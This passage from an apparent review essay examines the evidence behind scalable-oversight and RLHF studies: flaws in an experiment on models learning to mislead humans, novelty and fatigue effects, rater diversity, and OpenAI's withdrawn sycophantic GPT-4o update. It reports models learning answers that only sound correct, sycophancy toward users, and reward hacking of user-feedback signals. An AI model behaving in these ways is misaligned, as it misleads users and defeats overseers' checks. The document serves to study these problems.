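The time limit later became part of an argument about how the models were trained. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for QuALITY never received the text. The model in training received a version so shortened that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Without that information, a model has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to give answers that sound correct.

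Chandna and colleagues restored the missing text, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Training with the general reward then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy stayed at around 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the text, accuracy hardly rose above guessing, but it no longer fell as reward rose, as it had in the original experiment. The choice of model or the reasoning step therefore also made a difference.

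The original researchers' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the text from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack time to check long articles.

Hiding the source and limiting the time are different restrictions, so the reply's comparison with hurried people holds only in part. Someone with three minutes can still look up a quotation, but a reward model without the text can't check anything. The task-specific reward model also learned from judges in the earlier debate research, who had no time limit but could not see the full story.

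The results from Chandna and colleagues weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce models like the ones in the human study. They don't undermine the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from those particular models, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The programming result is less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model to see whether the missing text mattered.

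### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies use similar methods on other tasks. Their designs address some of the same problems, but none repeats the earlier experiments on summaries, code or RLHF, so they can't settle whether those findings hold with current models.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave raters an AI assistant to help them fact-check statements about which the AI was less confident. Unassisted people were already significantly more accurate than the AI on these statements, so the test was demanding because raters who simply copied the assistant would tend to do worse than they would alone.

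In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos alone and then again with AI scores. The researchers had replaced 26 of these scores with errors, and another 80 were correct, so about a quarter were wrong. At that rate, the method in the earlier example would raise accuracy by just over one point. Each planted score differed from the AI's original by at least two points, and the researchers kept only errors that raters could verify from the video. How well experts catch such errors may be a poor guide to how well they catch smaller or more ambiguous ones. Because everyone rated alone first, some of any improvement could also come from a second look at the video.

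*HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool for checking the answers of AI agents that browse the web. The 14 participants used both the tool and an ordinary chat interface, and could see a record of the agent's steps in both. The researchers measured time and effort as well as whether participants checked answers correctly, so the design can detect a tool that makes checking faster but not more accurate.

Scoring rules can also favour caution. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts judged 280 runs of AI-assisted social science research. If the human supervisor refused to approve a study because of a design flaw, the researchers counted this as a success. That makes sense for a system meant to keep unreliable claims from being published, but a supervisor who found a fatal flaw in every study would have a failure rate of zero. To interpret the failure rate, readers also need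 to know the share of sound studies that the supervisor rejected.

A shared critique may also make people agree without making them more accurate. In a feasibility study for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped the four notice the same real problems, or just drawn their attention to the same selection of issues. With one paper and no correct rating to compare against, the narrower spread could reflect either. McAleese and colleagues had raised a similar concern about RLHF, that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones that are consistent across raters.

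## Novelty, practice and fatigue

A tool that helps people check AI answers in their first hour with it may help them more, or less, after a month. Novelty is the extra interest, trust or suspicion that people bring to something new, and it fades with use. Practice makes people more skilled. Fatigue reduces their effort, over an afternoon or over months of the same work.

Novelty, practice and fatigue can each bias a comparison that lasts one session. Curiosity makes people pay closer attention to a new tool, so the session overstates its lasting benefit. Suspicion has the opposite effect. Lack of practice usually counts against the tool, because participants already know how to judge answers unaided but are still learning to use it. A short session also favours tiring methods, such as reading a long debate before every decision, because participants have little time to get tired. If the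 same people work under both conditions, practice improves results in the second condition and fatigue worsens them.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a tool has a lasting benefit of 2 points of accuracy, and novelty adds 8 points at first. If the novelty decays with a time constant of three sessions, the benefit in session $t$ is

$$b(t) = 2 + 8e^{-(t-1)/3}$$

The benefit is 10 points in the first session, 4.9 in the fourth and 2.4 in the tenth, with an average of about 4.7 over the ten sessions. Recruiting more people for the first session would make the 10-point estimate more precise but no closer to that average.

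Now suppose that practice with the tool adds a benefit that grows toward 8 points at the same rate as the novelty fades, or $8(1-e^{-(t-1)/3})$ in session $t$. The two changes cancel exactly, so the total benefit is 10 points in every session. A flat trend therefore doesn't rule out a novelty effect, because without further information a trend shows only the sum of all the changes.

### What oversight studies recorded about time

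Three oversight studies had people do enough work for novelty, practice or fatigue to matter, but none measured novelty. Bowman and colleagues did check for improvement, and five of their eight participants did better in the second half of the assisted questions. But even if all the answers were independent, the average rise of 0.7 points would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of nearly 7.

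The researchers noted that because the assisted questions came first, any learning would raise the unassisted scores and make the model look less useful. Fatigue would have the opposite effect, since people may have been more tired by the time they worked alone.

Michael and colleagues collected debates for about six months and encouraged judges to improve by showing them the correct answer after each debate and ranking them on a leaderboard. None of the team's robustness checks accounts for when a session took place. Judges had less practice with consultancy, which the team added later, but its novelty may also have made it more interesting. These effects bias the comparison between debate and consultancy in opposite directions, and the data can't separate them.

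The second study by Recchia and colleagues, which ran for several weeks, is the best place to look for change over time. Each participant answered the 48 questions in a different random order, so later questions were no harder on average than earlier ones. Comparing everyone's first 24 answers with their last 24 would give a standard error of about 1.2 points, small enough to detect a 4-point change with 90% power. The main analyses compare the groups, the recruitment waves, and people's confidence before and after researching a question, but they don't compare early answers with late ones.

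### Four weeks with a chatbot

Stronger evidence about novelty comes from trials in which people talked to a chatbot for weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activations to create five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version. Participants talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

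In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. A one-session study would have reported 11 points, while the average over the month was 7.4.

Fading novelty explains only part of the narrowing gap in ratings. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Researchers who followed only the warm versions would have seen a fall of about 3 points over the month and missed the rise for the cold versions.

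Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, were about equal for the warm and cold versions, and the difference did not change significantly over the month. But helpfulness ratings can change over time. The same trial randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and the rated helpfulness of the personal conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to the political ones. Personal conversations were also rated 2.6 points more engaging at first, but were not significantly more engaging over the month as a whole.

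Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers use in training overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their data support this well when the measure is how engaging people find a chatbot. The finding applies less directly to RLHF raters, because each participant rated conversations with a single model, whereas raters usually compare two answers. Professional raters may also be less charmed by a friendly tone than new users are. Because the conversations had no reference answers, the trial can't show whether people become better or worse at spotting errors.

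A trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers shows how instructions can hide a novelty effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days under nine conditions. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and barely changed. But the researchers had told everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day, so the steady use mostly shows that people followed instructions. Paid raters with a daily quota would look equally steady whether or not they had lost interest.

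Loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot and acknowledged that holidays or the season might be responsible. (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports further results from the same trial, so the two papers are not independent evidence.) A three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots with no AI, which lets researchers subtract changes that would have happened anyway.

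### Robots, a writing tool and online products

Researchers in human-robot interaction have long worried about novelty. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) defines a long-term interaction as one that continues after the novelty has faded, rather than one that lasts a set number of weeks. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot tried to get people moving during breaks. In the second session, fewer people stood up immediately and they were active for less time. Novelty is one possible explanation, and the paper also suggests that people are more polite to a robot they have just met. A tool that reminds raters to check their sources might lose its influence too, though raters, unlike the volunteers, have a job that depends on doing what the reminder asks.

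Measuring skill and interest separately makes such results easier to interpret. In *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021), people played a game with a robot in three sessions. Their scores changed significantly between sessions (p < 0.001), but their involvement with the robot did not (p = 0.56). This suggests that the scores changed because of practice rather than changing interest, though interest may still have declined modestly.

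Practice and novelty can also change together. One participant in *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022) felt better prepared as the sessions went on but reflected less, because the robot had become predictable. People who can guess what an AI critic will write may likewise read its critiques less carefully.

*Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) tested whether the appeal of an AI writing tool would last. Twelve people with scientific or technical expertise used it in ten sessions over three weeks to write opening posts that would interest the public in a technical topic. They took 4.27 sessions on average to become familiar with the tool, and then rated it 12.1% more useful than before (p < 0.005). Most of the increase came from learning to edit the tool's prompts.

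Practice with this tool evidently raised its usefulness ratings more than any loss of novelty lowered them, so a single session would have understated how useful people came to find it. But people can find a tool useful without becoming more accurate. Raters who must follow fixed guidelines also have less freedom to adapt a tool to themselves.

Technology companies face the same problem when they show a new feature to a random share of users. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Microsoft, distinguishes novelty from what it calls primacy, which is engagement that grows as people adopt a feature. Its method builds on difference-in-differences. Suppose people with the feature are 10 points more active than others in week one and 4 points more active in week four. The estimated change is 4 − 10 = −6 points, and anything that affects both groups equally, such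 as a holiday, cancels out.

An oversight study could apply the same subtraction to accuracy, but it would need more people. If scores in the two weeks are uncorrelated, the change in benefit has twice the variance of the benefit in either week, so detecting a 6-point change takes twice as many participants as detecting a 6-point benefit. This is a much bigger problem for a study with 20 participants than for a company with millions of users. Product experiments also tend to measure how much people use something, which is weak evidence of whether they judge it correctly.

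### Do raters get tired?

Kaufmann and colleagues warn that fatigue can make later choices less reliable. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of the question, found little sign of this in about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In one job, workers checked whether questions and answers about an image were correct. Those who completed at least 100 batches agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end, while their average time per check fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4.

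Only 177 of the 3,913 workers on that job did 100 batches, and anyone who got tired could leave. A follow-up experiment by Hata and colleagues shows how readily workers leave. Of 267 people who could see their score and needed 96% to have their work accepted, 200 stopped once they fell below it. Contractors with fixed hours can't quit so easily. The analysis also tracked people over their whole time on the job, including breaks, so it could easily have missed a slump towards the end of a long day.

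Workers may also put in less effort without a clear drop in accuracy. When workers wrote their own questions and answers about images, accuracy barely changed, but the share of distinct word pairs in their writing fell from 60.7% to 54.0%. RLHF raters whose effort declined in a similar way might habitually choose the longer answer, which would be right often enough to pass most checks.

A much smaller study points towards fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through seven batches of text. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last batches, where they also agreed with each other less. The trend was clear for two of the three. However, runs also get longer when one label becomes more common, even if annotators are just as careful. With three equally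 common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5. If the shares shift to 60%, 20% and 20%, it rises to 1.8.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference labels for signs that a rater's state changed during the work. A reward model could learn these changes, but the paper treats this as a possibility to investigate, not an established effect.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that people who oversee AI agents may be losing attention if they spend less time on each review but approve just as much. By that measure, the Mechanical Turk workers might have looked tired when they were only well practised. Users of AI agents interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues also described deliberately checking less when little was at stake or time was short. Planting known errors among the items helps to distinguish practice from reduced effort.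 Reviewers who speed up and still catch the errors have probably become more skilled, while those who speed up and miss more are making less effort, though not necessarily because they are tired.

### Designs that separate the three

Researchers need to follow the same people through repeated sessions. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most studies of robots in public places combine data from different users. If bored users stop coming, average interest among those who remain can rise even though nobody has become more interested.

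In an oversight study, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to use a tool from the first session and the other half from the fifth. In session five, everyone would have equal experience with the task, but the tool would be new to only half of them. The difference between the groups would then reflect experience with the tool, which includes both fading novelty and growing skill. Asking participants separately about their interest, as in the robot game, would help distinguish the two effects. A rest day can help identify fatigue, because people recover from tiredness but keep most of what they have learned.

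Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking raters about some items twice and randomizing the order. If half the raters see an item early and half see it late, a difference between the two groups' average ratings reflects the item's position rather than the item itself.

A familiarization period lets people learn a tool before measurement begins. Long and colleagues' result suggests that a few practice questions may not be enough. In the invented example above, excluding the first three sessions lowers the average benefit from 4.7 points to 3.3, which is closer to the lasting benefit of 2 points but still too high. Researchers should also report the early sessions, since some people will only ever use a tool occasionally.

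In a counterbalanced study, half the participants start with the tool and half start without it, then they switch. Suppose the tool adds 2 points and practice adds 4 points to the second session. The tool appears to lower scores by 2 points for people who use it first and raise them by 6 for people who use it second. The average is the correct 2 points. This fails if people learn more from working with the tool than from working without it. If starting with the tool adds 6 points to the second session and starting without it adds only 2, the apparent effects are −4 and +4, which average to zero even though the tool still adds 2 points. Counterbalancing also doesn't remove novelty effects, because the tool is new to people whenever they first use it.

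A delayed follow-up can show whether people learned something lasting. Researchers test them without the tool some weeks later and check whether they still judge better than a group that never had it. Here too, the result may depend on the measure. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers asked some participants to stop using AI for a time. Two weeks after the trial ended, 442 people answered a survey, and those who had given up AI still reported using it less. ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them also showed a reduction, but it was not statistically significant.

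The longer researchers wait to follow up, the more participants they lose. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and about a year later surveyed 439 of them again. Of those 439, 331 (75%) still used chatbots. The true share for the original group would be 28% if everyone who failed to return had given up chatbots, and 91% if they all still used them.

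## From studies to large-scale deployment

Even a study that follows people for months covers only its own participants, using one system for tasks the researchers chose. Developers may rely on its result for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The result carries over only if the differences between the two settings don't change the effect, or if researchers can correct for them.

### Conditions for transfer, and reweighting

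A study needs to match the product only in the ways that affect the result. If a critique tool helps people of all ages equally, it doesn't matter that every participant was 22. But users may know less about the subject than the participants did, or bring longer and vaguer tasks. Their incentives may differ, since a user who accepts wrong advice about a tax return can lose money and a paid participant can't. The product's model may also make different mistakes from the one in the study.

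A different mix of people is the easiest of these to correct. If researchers measured the effect $\delta_g$ in each group $g$, and that group makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the users, the expected effect among users is

$$\sum_g \pi_g\,\delta_g$$

Suppose an oversight method raises experts' accuracy by 15 points and lowers novices' accuracy by 2. In a study where 80% of the participants are experts, the average gain is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 2 = 11.6 points. If only 10% of users are experts, the average effect is 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.3 points. The method lowers average accuracy whenever experts make up less than about 12% of users.

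The corrected estimate can be very imprecise. Suppose the study had 16 experts and four novices, and the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. The study's average has a standard error of about 2.2 points, while the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.5 points because it depends almost entirely on the four novices. The true effect among users could therefore be roughly 9 points above or below the corrected estimate.

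Researchers can use the same formula to reweight by kind of task. But they can only reweight by characteristics they recorded, and none of the preference-learning studies that Muslimani and Taylor surveyed gave enough information about its participants. Reweighting also can't correct for incentives or model behaviour that nobody in the study experienced.

### PRISM and differences between people

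In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) examined how much human feedback depends on who gives it. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each on a slider from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about the participant's values or a controversial subject.

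The models' ranking depended on who took part and what they talked about. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and the opposite was true of Claude 2.

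Some of this movement is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models were hard to tell apart. A shift of several places in one region is convincing only if it is larger than the shifts seen in random samples of the same size. PRISM has samples of about 300 people each from the US and the UK, but it is a weak source on other individual countries. According to *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset of people's values, PRISM includes only nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil.

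Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US and UK samples, took each group's highest-rated model, and checked how the wider sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider sample liked less.

A model that suited people well on average could also suit a minority less well. In the US sample, models chosen by groups of 100 white participants suited the whole population at least as well as models chosen by representative groups, but they suited non-white participants less well. Even the most popular model in the US sample was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

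The rankings are of little use today, because the models are three years old and had instructions to answer in 50 words or fewer. But the finding that small groups choose less reliably does not depend on those models.

### Whether different raters produce different models

Differences between raters affect users only if the trained model reflects them. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate the same set of answers, then trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those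 trained on Black participants'.

All three differences were significant, but the tests pool results from seven language models trained on ratings from the same people, so they don't show that other raters would produce similar gaps. The method of handling disagreement between raters had a bigger effect than the choice of group. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 8.4 points more than training on the majority verdict.

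Recruiting varied people also achieves little if the answers they choose between are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that values varied widely within each country. But when models wrote four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values, so raters who wanted such an answer usually couldn't choose one.

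To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to relabel PRISM's conversations, picking whichever answer better matched a given value. Models trained on PRISM's original answers hardly moved towards that value. When the researchers replaced those answers with sets a model wrote to "represent diverse values", the trained models beat the originals in about 70–90% of comparisons. The same automated judge labelled both sets, so the improvement came from the answers.

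In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 of the original PRISM raters compare four models blind, two years after they gave their first ratings. One model was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and another also learned an adjustment for each individual. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the first model 4.3 points higher than an ordinary Llama model and the personalised one 5.8 points higher.

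Personalisation added only about 1.5 points (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple tests). This suggests that people's preferences overlap enough for one model, trained on a varied group, to serve most of them fairly well. However, only about a third of the original participants took part, and the personalised model may have had little to learn from because the answers in PRISM were similar to one another.

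### Medical advice from chatbots

Ratings show which answers people like, but those may not be the answers that help them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured whether chatbots improved people's decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

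The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran 300 conversations in which another language model played the patient.

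| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real users with a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Chatbot users did no better at choosing a course of action, but each comparison with the control group has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the chatbots may have helped slightly but probably not a lot.

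In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of all the conversations, and users often left it out of their final answer. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in users' final answers, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

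Tests with simulated users would have missed much of this. Simulated users named a relevant condition nearly twice as often as real users did, and they found different scenarios difficult. With only ten scenarios per model, the estimates of how closely the two groups agreed on difficulty are imprecise, but they rule out close agreement.

PRISM-X included a similar test, in which GPT-4o played each participant. Its combined rankings put the four models in the same order as the real rankings did, but it identified an individual's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also ranked the first model it saw as best 45% of the time. Simulated users may be adequate for finding large differences between models, but Kirk and colleagues found that they predict individual preferences poorly.

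The medical study differs from real use because its participants weren't ill. A real patient knows more about the symptoms and has more reason to read the advice carefully, but may also be frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The exact percentages probably don't apply to current chatbots, but the study is still strong evidence that a model's score on its own can't replace a test with people.

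### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI could test its models on far more people than any academic study, yet it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI described the updated model as sycophantic in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

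Three kinds of test before the release bore on the model's personality:

| Test | What OpenAI examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Small-scale A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
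| Expert testers | Staff's impressions after long conversations with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The expert testers did not explicitly identify it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

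User ratings had influenced the training as well as the tests. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, including to memory, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

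The A/B test was therefore poorly suited to catching the problem. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings encourages flattery, and a test that counts the same ratings records the flattery as an improvement.

A larger test would not have fixed this. Suppose users approve of flattering answers 4 points more often, although those answers are no better. With 2,000 ratings of each version and approval near 50%, the measured difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With 2 million ratings of each, the standard error falls to 0.05 points, and the company can be almost certain that the answers have improved when they have not. OpenAI did not publish the size of its test, but even a thousandth of its weekly users would have been 500,000 people.

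A few expert testers came closer to identifying the problem than the metrics did, because they could react to any of the model's behavior, not just what someone had decided to measure. But their warning was vague, and OpenAI reported it after learning that it was justified. To know how much weight such doubts deserve, a company would also have to record how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine.

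OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, considered an early testing phase for volunteers, and promised to give expert testing more weight. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction.

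### How much people prefer agreement

OpenAI suggested that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three preference datasets. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user, then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

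| Dataset | Raters | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, raters slightly preferred agreement, often in cases where the user was right. Visitors to Chatbot Arena rewarded agreement with false moral claims far more than the other two groups did. The raters, prompts, instructions and answers all differed between datasets, so these figures can't show which difference was responsible. Still, researchers could reach opposite conclusions about such claims depending on where they collected ratings. None of the three datasets contains ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, so the results are compatible with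 OpenAI's account.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a cause of sycophancy that most user studies would miss. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Chatbots with memory often have such information, while participants in a study usually start with an empty conversation. The same model may therefore be more agreeable in the product than in the study.

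### Feedback signals in deployed products

Other developers have also found that a feedback signal can improve while the model gets worse. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a deployed chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions from its users. The study tested two versions on at least a million prompts each. Love reactions rose by 9.7% in the version that gave this goal moderate weight and by 28% in the version that gave it heavy weight. The chatbot's tone also became more "positive and bubbly", and the heavily weighted version showed reward hacking, meaning it raised its score in ways the designers did not intend.

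Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a longer record of the same kind of work. It covers 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team considered five signals from users: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written comments. It used only continued conversations and thumbs-ups, and only to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons, because the user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Nie and colleagues consider the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open problem.

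After the public launch, each new version went to a random share of users, typically 10%, for seven days. Seven of the eight versions increased both measures of engagement, by up to 8.8% for breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% for depth (how much they used them, among those who used them at all). These randomised comparisons are very large, so they are good evidence about engagement in the first week. They can't show whether the gains last once the novelty fades, or whether chatting more is good for people.

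Depth can also rise without anyone chatting more. Suppose half of the users chat for 2 minutes a week and half for 10, an average of 6. If half of the 2-minute users leave, the average rises to 7.3 minutes, a 22% increase. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both measures, as Meta did.

### When training changes the model

Even a study with the right people, tasks and measure describes only the model its participants used. Developers then train the next model on what people approved of, which changes the mistakes people see.

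Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle, and raters catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 78 in total. If training removes exactly those 78, the next model makes 8 obvious errors and 14 subtle ones. The same raters would catch about 52% of these 22 errors. The earlier detection rate of 78% no longer applies, even though the raters are as skilled as before and the new model makes far fewer errors. If training also made the model's errors more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the rate would fall further.

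Reward models have the same difficulty, because training can lead the language model to produce answers unlike those the raters judged. For example, Meta's reward model scored answers from the twelfth version of its characters higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, well above the usual 50–65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. When real users tried the new version, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, and gather new conversations and annotations after each release, much as Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training.

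New ratings keep the reward model up to date, but they can also reinforce faults such as sycophancy. In PRISM-X, the models trained on people's earlier preferences were more sycophantic than the others by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale. Participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher, by about 2.3 points out of 100 for each point of sycophancy, even after the researchers accounted for length and other traits. By that estimate, the extra sycophancy was worth only about 1 point in the ratings, but a developer who trained on the new ratings would be rewarding it again.

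PRISM-X also found that the share of its participants who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32% between 2023 and 2025. Yet 92% said the instructions for AI they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. A 2023 study may therefore still be a fair guide to what people say they want, even though the models have changed and many of the novices who took part now have years of practice.

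## Why studies stay small and how their findings are cited

Researchers usually have to rerun an old study to find out whether its result holds for newer models and more practised users. Pay is the easiest cost to measure, but it is often not the only limit on a study's size.

### What a study costs

In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers earned $17.50 per question and answered 48 questions each, so each participant cost $840 and all 106 cost about $89,000 before bonuses. People in the first wave could earn another $100 by explaining their answers. Those in the second wave received $20 for reading the instructions and $15 for each correct answer on up to 45 questions, or about $500 each at their accuracy of 75%. With bonuses, the total could have reached $116,000 for one comparison between people with AI-written research guidance and people without it.

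That comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 3 points. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many people and about $356,000 in basic pay. The researchers had planned only to detect a difference of 8 points, and participants' scores varied so little that around 20 people would have been enough to detect it. A team that has to guess how much scores will vary can easily recruit too many participants or too few.

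The same team's first study had more participants but cost far less, because each person answered only four questions, in about half an hour. It paid 192 people £18.16 each, just under £3,500 in total. The freelancers were supposed to research every question for 20 minutes, or about 1,700 hours in total. With a fixed budget, researchers have to choose between many quick judges and a few thorough ones.

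Bowman and colleagues chose the second option, although pay was probably not what kept their sample small. Participants earned at least $20 an hour, and the five-minute limit on QuALITY questions meant that each participant spent at most 17 hours on all 200 questions. At the minimum rate, another participant would have cost about $330. But the team also ran extensive pilots and corresponded with participants, who each sent several pages of questions and comments.

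Human debaters make a study harder to organise. Each of the 154 human debates in Michael and colleagues' study needed two debaters and a judge, for a total of 462 places to fill. Nobody could judge two questions about the same story, and the team set aside hours each week when debaters could work at the same time. The team blamed the uneven timing of its experimental conditions on limited engineering capacity, participants' availability and its own lack of foresight.

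Some studies also need experts who aren't counted as participants. For Recchia and colleagues' second study, specialists in law, surgery and Lojban wrote or adapted the questions so that participants couldn't find the answers by searching for the exact wording. The specialists also checked the answer key. University researchers usually need approval from an ethics committee too, which mostly adds time, and they may need it again if they change the procedure.

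Delays matter because models change quickly. In a study Recchia and colleagues published in 2025, participants worked with 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) warns that repeating its experiments may give different results if OpenAI updates or retires the models. Once a company withdraws a model, researchers can't add participants to a small study under the original conditions.

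### AI models as judges

Researchers can avoid most of these costs by replacing the human judge with a language model, much as a simulated teacher replaces a person in preference learning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". They tested 128 questions from each of nine tasks, using about 5 million calls to language models. At $17.50 an answer, having a person judge each question once would have cost about $20,000 for a single oversight method.

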